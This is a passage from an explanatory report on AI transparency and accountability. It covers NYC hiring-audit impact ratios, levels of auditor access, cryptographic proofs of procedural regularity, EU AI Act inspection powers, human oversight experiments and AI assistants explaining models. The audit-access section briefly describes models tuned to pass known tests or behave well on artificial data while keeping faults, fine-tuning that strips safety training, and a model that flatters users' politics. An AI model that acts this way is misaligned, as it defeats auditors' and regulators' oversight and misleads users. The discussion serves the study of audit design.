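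The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic evidence on what companies disclose. The researchers give major developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues reported an average of 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to a passage quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, companies were least transparent about training data and computing power, and also differed most in this area.

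The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. The 2025 edition appeared in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether the law has worked. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most of its competitors, though a company that isn't competing to build the most capable model may have less to lose by disclosing.

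Some details would help readers much more than rivals. A competitor gains little from learning that a developer trained on its customers' conversations, or when it stopped collecting data. Unusual data sources, the proportions in which sources are mixed and the cleaning methods are more sensitive. The state could require developers to disclose these to a regulator in confidence, a possibility Hattingh raises as a point in xAI's favour. AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of all twelve topics, regardless of how sensitive each is. The EU template distinguishes between them more, requiring developers to name the most heavily scraped domains but to disclose little about private licences. An illustrator could at least check a completed template for the large site where she posts her work, though her own small site probably wouldn't be listed.

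### What a training summary cannot explain

All four publication duties counter secrecy. They do little to close the expertise gap, since a reader still has to know what a missing date or a named dataset implies. They also do not make a model's computation easier to follow.

The description of training in xAI's motion shows why. Engineers first train a model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then refine it with smaller, selected datasets, adjust its code and test the variations to see which works best. Developers can therefore produce different models from the same data, and those models may answer the same question differently. Even a complete list of the data doesn't determine which answer a user will get.

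Suppose the language model in the lender example reads a borrower's application and letter and recommends refusal. The borrower reads in the developer's summary that the developer trained the model on public web pages, licensed books and synthetic data. If the summary gives dates, she may learn that the training data predates a recent change in her industry, which would be a reason to distrust the recommendation. She will not learn which sentence in her letter counted against her, or whether any did. The developer's safety framework would not help either, because it deals only with catastrophes.

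If the lender had used 500 decision trees instead, she would not even have the summary, because AB 2013 applies to systems that generate content and a credit score does not count as such content.

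## What can an audit establish, and what access does it need?

In an outcome audit, the auditor records what a system decided about a set of people and compares the results across groups. A regulator can find out whether a lender refuses women more often than men by comparing refusal rates, without a summary of the training data or a reading of the model's 500 decision trees. Because the auditor doesn't examine why the system gave an output, a model nobody can explain is as easy to audit this way as a scorecard. New York City has required audits of this kind for some hiring software since July 2023.

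### The impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

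impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool picks 24 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for interview. The women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination case under another law.

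The tool selected women at three-fifths of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.60. With 100 people in each group, a tool that treated both alike would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. If it had selected 6 of 25 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce such a gap more than one time in five. In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selects men and women almost equally, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79 because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

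None of the 76 rejected women can learn from the ratio why the tool rejected her. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 16 more women, but the audit doesn't identify them, and any one of the 76 might have been rejected whatever her sex. The audit also doesn't show whether the men who applied were better qualified or the tool penalised something like a career break. A good ratio doesn't explain individual rejections either. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample, even though every rejection would be arbitrary.

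Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is then 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate, which the required calculation would not show.

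### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The team drew its sample from a list that even included employers already known to have posted an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues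 call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.80. This may be because employers didn't post the unfavorable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Not posting can be rational for an employer, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

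For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because one audit can report dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.80 for the audit to count toward the 53 percent.

The team's more serious finding concerned the data. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. If a tool selected s of the n people known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unclassified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between these limits:

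s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the example where the tool selected 24 of 100 women, suppose there are 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 24 in 150 and their ratio 0.40. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.23. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographics as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

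Some audits had little to do with the tool. The rules let an auditor use test data if the employer lacks enough real data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The rules also let employers pool their data. This makes sense for a small firm, but readers often could not tell how much of an audit, if any, concerned the employer that posted it.

### How the city enforced the law

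The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

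The law let the department investigate without waiting for a complaint, but it rarely did. This was a poor fit for a law whose breaches are mostly invisible to candidates. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why so few people complained, or to investigate all the potential violations. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

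WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has since given the department more staff, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. It predicts more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's main concerns. More staff would help with badly done audits, but less with employers that have quietly decided the law doesn't apply to them, unless the department asks those employers how they use their software.

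### What each level of access adds

A New York audit requires only a record of who applied and who was selected. Black-box access would also let an auditor submit new inputs. The auditor could then take the 100 women's applications, change only the details that reveal their sex, and run them again. If the tool now selected 40 instead of 24, the difference could not be due to qualifications, which would be the same. If it still selected 24, it could nevertheless be penalising career breaks, which the auditor left unchanged.

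Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should often have much more than black-box access. White-box access lets them inspect a model's weights and internal computation, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access, as the paper calls it, gives them information about how the developer built and tested the system. The table adds outcome records, as used in New York, for comparison.

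| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | Past applicants and decisions | Differences between groups |
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | The effect of changing a fact, and failures on inputs the auditor thinks to try |
| White-box | Weights, internal computation and the ability to retrain | Failures that are hard to reach by guessing, hidden abilities, and information the model represents internally |
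| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Harmful or unrepresentative data, shortcuts in development, and untested fixes |

The main argument for white-box access is that no one can test every possible input to a model. An auditor who has a neural network's weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the results to search for inputs that make the model fail. With a model made of decision trees, the auditor could list every cut-off and test applicants on both sides of each one. Further training can also expose abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. In experiments cited by Casper and colleagues, training on a small number of harmful examples undid much of a language model's safety training.

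White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is very hard to establish with a finite number of tests. The paper's example is a language model that may flatter its users' political views. Testers can try many conversations and find no flattery, but the next one might contain some. If a separate program could not determine from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. However, methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, according to the paper.

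Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and records of past tests, reveals problems that even a complete copy of the model would not. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. A list of the tests a developer has already run would let an auditor concentrate on what the developer missed.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and how it would behave in use. It also works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Google went further when it lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as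 testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur's position is compatible with the claim that black-box access is insufficient, and which of them matters more depends on the question. A complete record of outcomes is enough to determine whether a tool selected women less often than men among last year's applicants, and access to the weights would not change the count. Journalists likewise found the bias in Rotterdam's welfare model by running it. But experts found the hidden function in New York's DNA software only when they read the code. Black-box testing is also weak against a firm that knows the tests, because the firm can correct the model's answers to them and leave the fault in place, much as Slack and colleagues' deceptive models behaved well on artificial data.

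Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit report state what access its auditors had and what methods they used. This would be easy to adopt, and a reader of a New York audit could see that the auditor had looked only at a spreadsheet of results.

### Inspection without publication

Giving auditors deeper access raises the same worry about leaks as the TrueAllele cases did, but a stolen copy of a powerful model could itself be dangerous. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard.

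The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let auditors send in the analyses they want to run. This gives auditors most of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the weights. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one. But the results of some analyses would let a recipient reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

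Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional rules add a legal safeguard, as they do for accountants who see a company's unpublished finances. According to the paper, developers regularly hire researchers from each other, so a developer's employees may be more likely than its auditors to carry secrets to a competitor.

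All these arrangements keep the secret by limiting who sees it, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. That trust is weakest where the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. New York's rules bar auditors who helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer still hires the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both regulated firms and their outside auditors had reported false data.

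### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes using it to demonstrate "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. The paper notes that publishing a rule doesn't achieve this, because people can still wonder whether the organisation used that rule in their case.

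*Accountable Algorithms* combines two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so that an organisation can show it followed a decision policy while keeping all or part of the policy secret. A commitment is a short code, computed from a piece of information, that locks in the information without revealing it. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares it to a sealed envelope. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed information is true without revealing anything else about it.

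The invented scorecard from the refused-loan example is simple enough to show how this could work. It has ten lines, each worth a number of points, and the applicant scored 20 + 5 + 20 + 10 = 55. Suppose the lender wants to prove that total without revealing the points for any line. It can commit to each number m with this formula:

C = gᵐ · hʳ (mod p)

Here g, h and p are public numbers, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. The lender picks a random number r and keeps it secret. "Mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Without r, anyone could work out the points by trying every value from 0 to 40. With suitably large numbers, the lender can't find a different m and r that give the same C, so it can't change the points later.

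1. Before it takes applications, the lender publishes the ten descriptions ("one missed payment", "over 70 percent of the limit in use" and so on) with a commitment for each.
2. The applicant picks out the four lines that match her own facts.
3. She multiplies those four commitments together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the four scores, and its random number is the sum of the four random numbers.
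4. The lender tells her that her score is 55 and gives her the sum of the random numbers, R.
5. She calculates g⁵⁵ · hᴿ (mod p). If the result equals her product, the four hidden numbers add up to 55.

She has checked the lender's arithmetic and knows that the lender scored her with the same table as everyone else who received those ten commitments. If the lender had taken off five points because of her surname, the check would have failed. More elaborate proofs could also hide the score and show only that it was below the pass mark of 65.

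None of this proves that the table is fair or that it predicts who repays. The lender might also have ignored the score and refused the applicant for another reason, unless it had committed to the pass mark and the decision rule too. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy. The applicant still doesn't know why she scored 55, so she has less of an explanation than a pair of reason codes would give her.

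Disclosing scores also gradually reveals how they are calculated. If a customer with one missed payment scores 55, and a friend who differs only in having no missed payments scores 75, they can work out that one missed payment lowers the score by 20 points. A lender that told thousands of customers their scores could not keep a simple scoring table secret for long.

The technique may suit the state better than it suits lenders, because some official secrecy is hard to avoid. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently with them, without alerting the people under investigation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* adds records that officials can't back-date.

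Larger models are harder to verify. An organisation might prove that a committed model produced a particular output, but proving that it trained the model as it claims takes far more computation. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says one leading type of proof requires too much computation to be practical for machine-learning training, and describes a method that needs less. The summary is undated, so the requirements may have fallen since. Kroll and colleagues also stress that such tools work much better when engineers build them in from the start; a lender, for example, can't go back and commit to the table it used last year.

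### Who has a legal right to look

Most of these methods need the developer's cooperation, which a regulator can compel only if a law allows it. In the EU, the strongest powers over general-purpose models belong to the European Commission, which exercises them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help.

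For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but "appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include white-box analysis on the provider's own computers, though a provider might argue that weights are excluded. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires officials and experts to keep trade secrets and source code confidential and to request only data they strictly need, but trade secrecy gives the provider no general right to refuse access.

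Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a separate route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator for unpublished data and must show independence from commercial interests, a secure way of handling the data, and a project about systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but it must then propose another way to give access. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. The data may cover how the platform's algorithms perform, but researchers get no general right to inspect a model's weights.

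Illinois has gone furthest in the United States with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill also sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of audit results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

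| Power | Who examines | What they examine | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An auditor hired by the employer | Selection or scoring rates | A summary of the results |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and the model | Little, because of confidentiality duties |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a regulator | Platform data | The researchers' findings |
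| SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the law | Audit results, under the law's publication rules |

A compliance audit is closer to a check of what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity than to an outcome audit. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the safety tests described in its published framework, even if those tests were too weak to find anything. Whether the Illinois audits go further will depend on auditors' access and expertise. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build auditing expertise.

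A credit-scoring model is neither a frontier model nor a general-purpose one, so the Illinois audits and the Commission's Article 92 powers will not apply to it. In the EU, national authorities will supervise such high-risk systems. Article 74 of the AI Act lets these authorities see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The requirements they will check do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

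## Which rules help people and officials who lack technical expertise?

A national authority that obtains a lender's source code under Article 74 of the AI Act still needs someone who can read it. Lawmakers have tried to close this expertise gap by requiring simpler information or by giving its recipients expert help. Whether a rule helps depends on what the recipient has to decide. A borrower who was refused a loan has to decide whether to complain, a loan officer whether to overrule a score, and a judge or regulator whether the lender broke the law.

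### Plain language for affected people

Article 12 of the GDPR requires controllers to use "clear and plain language", and Colorado's new law has a similar rule. Neither makes a lender check whether borrowers understand what it sends them.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) ran such a check with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. In their scenario, a small neural network used six facts to score applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered an applicant's score, similar to reason codes that also give the size of each effect. Others saw a curve of how the score would change if one fact changed. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from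 this explanation".

People who had only the chart got 68 percent of the answerable questions right but recognised only 29 percent of the unanswerable ones as such. People who had the curve recognised 16 percent. In earlier interviews, the team saw people guess when information was missing, for instance by treating the shape of a curve as evidence of a factor's importance.

A borrower who reads "debt" in a refusal letter will probably understand that debt counted against her. She may also conclude, without support from the letter, that paying some of it off would be enough or that debt matters most for every applicant. The word is already simple, so simpler wording wouldn't help, but a sentence explaining what she can't infer from the reason might. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) likewise argues that technical details alone do not give credit applicants knowledge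 they can act on.

Representation helps people who lack expertise by sending the information to someone better able to use it. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and noyb represented the Austrian whom an energy company had refused. Houston's teachers had a union that could hire an expert. Such an organisation can spread the cost of expertise over many people and apply what it learns to later cases. But someone first has to suspect a mistake and find an organisation willing to take it up. In Colorado, an advocacy group could only pass its findings to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law.

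### Human oversight by staff

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the deployer's staff oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the staff must be able, as far as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one does not apply yet.

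Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is a modest demand. An inspector would also find it hard to verify. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions that an employer could answer with evidence, such as whether more than one person reviews each case, whether staff can adjust a ranking, and whether the system logs their adjustments.

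According to the passage quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is meant partly to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan.

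About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw a model's grades for each applicant, broken down by characteristic. One model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the other, "fair" model ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the first model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

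The professionals followed the two models equally often. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. They were not following it blindly, since they chose even an applicant with a much better grade only about 55 percent of the time. They were paid according to how well the chosen applicants performed, not how fair their choices were, so they had a reason to ignore the warning. Real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough.

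Article 4 of the AI Act adds a duty to train staff, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the 2026 Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. They need not guarantee any individual a specific level, according to the new text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A recital of the regulation explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The European Union rejected the Council's purely voluntary version, so employers must still take some measures.

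A bank could probably now comply by offering its loan officers a sensible course, even if some of them learned little from it. That is a loss for anyone who depends on those officers. But in the Commission's experiment, the researchers had already told the professionals the most important fact about their model. The professionals asked for guidance on when to override the model, which a general course on AI may not provide.

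### When a clear model makes errors harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, four-fifths of them with the help of a model. All versions of the model made the same predictions and differed only in whether they used two facts or eight, and whether participants could see the weights.

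Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-fact model, whose weights were hidden. On average, people would have done better to accept the prediction than to adjust it.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model err. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The team found the same result when it repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

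The likely cause is information overload, because people focused on the weights may not notice an unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared.

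Both changes would be cheap for a bank to adopt. A loan officer could record an opinion of the application before seeing the score, and the software could flag unusual combinations of facts. The experiments used laypeople and a few unusual apartments, so a bank should test the changes on its own staff first.

The case for scorecards still stands. A borrower checking the four lines of her own scorecard has only one case and a strong motive to check it, while an official may have dozens in a day. Visible weights let both of them check the addition, but they need to know about apartments or borrowers to notice that the formula has left out something important.

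### Experts in court

Courts usually deal with the expertise gap by hearing from experts. Each side can bring its own, and a judge can appoint one, as the court in Vienna did to work out what information CK should receive. US federal judges have this power under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The appointed expert is paid from public funds in criminal cases and by the parties in most civil cases. A judge may also take on a technical adviser, who explains the subject but doesn't testify, and the parties may have no chance to question the adviser about a mistake.

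The choice of expert can affect whether a defendant gets access to code. In the two TrueAllele appeals, Pickett won access to the code that Chubbs had been refused, partly because Pickett's expert was a software engineer who could explain what he would do with it.

Such help is expensive. Mark Perlin estimated that reading the program would take eight and a half years, which is about 17,000 working hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that would cost $3.4 million. Perlin was arguing against disclosure when he made the estimate, and no competent reviewer would read every line. But even one percent of those hours would cost $34,000.

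Federal law lets a defendant who cannot afford an expert ask the judge for public money to hire one, if the expert's services are necessary. When the software is secret, the defendant may need an expert to explain why one is necessary. Explanation software is unlikely to substitute for an expert. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that tax lawyers found the output of such software completely unlike the explanations they were used to working with.

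### Expertise for regulators

A regulator can build expertise over many cases, which is much harder for a court that hears one software dispute in five years. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but it sets no number. Member states had to designate these authorities by August 2025, yet about a year later Future of Privacy Forum could identify only eight of the 27 as having notified the Commission of their central contact point, three of them provisionally. This count measures administrative progress, and a country that is late in notifying may still employ good engineers.

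The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models. National authorities may also call on the panel's members, sometimes for a fee. This would suit a small country that only occasionally needs a specialist in neural networks. It would be a poor substitute for permanent staff, because an authority needs some understanding of a system before it can ask an outside expert a useful question.

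The Omnibus concentrates expertise further by making the AI Office solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. This gives the systems that are hardest to understand to the body that sees the most of them. A national authority will generally remain responsible for a bank's credit model.

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ researchers who can test the most capable models. They give governments technical knowledge that otherwise almost only AI companies would have. But they concentrate on dangers such as hacking and cannot order a lender to change its scorecard.

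Sometimes a regulator needs diligence more than advanced training. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found in its hiring audits, although much of the evidence was in documents the companies had published.

### AI assistants as interpreters

A borrower can now ask an AI assistant to explain a lender's formula, and a small law firm can have one read source code. This costs far less than an expert's time, so it could narrow the expertise gap for all four groups, but that depends heavily on what the user can check.

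Suppose the lender that refused the borrower with 55 points publishes only a formula. It gives her 1.00 for her one missed payment (no missed payments would give 2.00), 0.25 for her card use, 1.00 for her oldest account and 0.50 for her time in the job, and the pass mark is 3.25. An assistant could tell her that she scored 2.75, and that using 60 percent of her credit limit would raise her score by 0.65 to 3.40. She can confirm this with the formula and a calculator. If she asks why a missed payment lowers her score so much, the assistant may reply that people who miss one payment tend to miss more. This is plausible, but they can't check it because neither has seen the lender's data.

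In *Explanation Navigator*, some participants could question a chatbot while they studied the explanations. When the chart or curve could not answer a question, the chatbot told them so and showed them a different explanation that could. They then took the test without the chatbot. They recognised 66 percent of the unanswerable questions about the chart, up from 29 percent, and 61 percent of those about the curve, up from 16 percent. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell".

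This is good evidence that an assistant can teach people to read an explanation, but Xuan and colleagues built theirs carefully. Ordinary software calculated every figure, and the language model worked from a prepared list of what each kind of explanation can and cannot show. In the interviews, a version that only supplied another explanation had not corrected people's misunderstandings.

General-purpose assistants work without such a list. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts produced by methods such as SHAP, with and without a language model's description. The descriptions raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The gain was largest for those who knew least about such charts. The experiment did not test whether anyone understood the charts better, so it does not show whether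 the extra trust was deserved.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

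| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

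More worryingly, participants said in 83 percent of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for the model's own written reasoning. A different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not describe how the first model had worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns of explanations that are readable and persuasive but do not match the model's decision process.

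Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test. They were right 72.5 percent of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent with its predictions alone. The model alone was right 60 percent of the time, so people who saw explanations must have rejected some of its mistakes. The questions test reasoning about a short text, so people could probably check the explanation against it.

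Access to the evidence seems to matter elsewhere too. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that non-experts checking factual claims looked at the sources less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 71 to 83 percent when they used a language model that cited sources. Helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But a borrower has no training in statistics equivalent to the medical training that lets doctors judge a citation.

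AI assistants are therefore probably narrowing the expertise gap most for tasks whose results a layperson can verify. A defence lawyer who receives millions of pages can ask an assistant to find every mention of a software error, then open each page and read it. This weakens the tactic Pasquale called obfuscation. But the lawyer can't tell from the pages the assistant found whether it missed others.

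Source code is harder for a lawyer to verify, but an AI assistant could still help at the stage where Chubbs failed. It could use a program's manuals and published articles to draft a list of functions for an engineer to examine, which would save some of the engineer's paid time. Once a court grants access, a protective order may prohibit sending the code to an AI company's servers, in which case the assistant would have to run on the stand-alone computer where the expert reads the code.

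## What can interpretability research show about why a model gave an output?

An expert who reads a language model's source code learns little about why it gave an answer, because its answers depend on billions of unlabelled weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those weights compute. They study the steps between input and output, which SHAP and LIME do not examine, and sometimes change those steps. Much of the leading work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because outsiders generally cannot inspect the weights of commercial models.

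### Activations, features and interventions

A language model divides a text into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. Some layers move information between tokens, and others process the information at each token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, the activations depend on the text, so they are a record of how the model processed that text.

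A single number in that record rarely has a clear meaning. One artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Researchers can train a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a model's activations, such as whether the user is a woman. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not have used it. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for.

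A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to list. It learns a large set of patterns, or features, and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few active features account for each activation. Researchers then label a feature, for example "Texas", by reading passages in which it is active.

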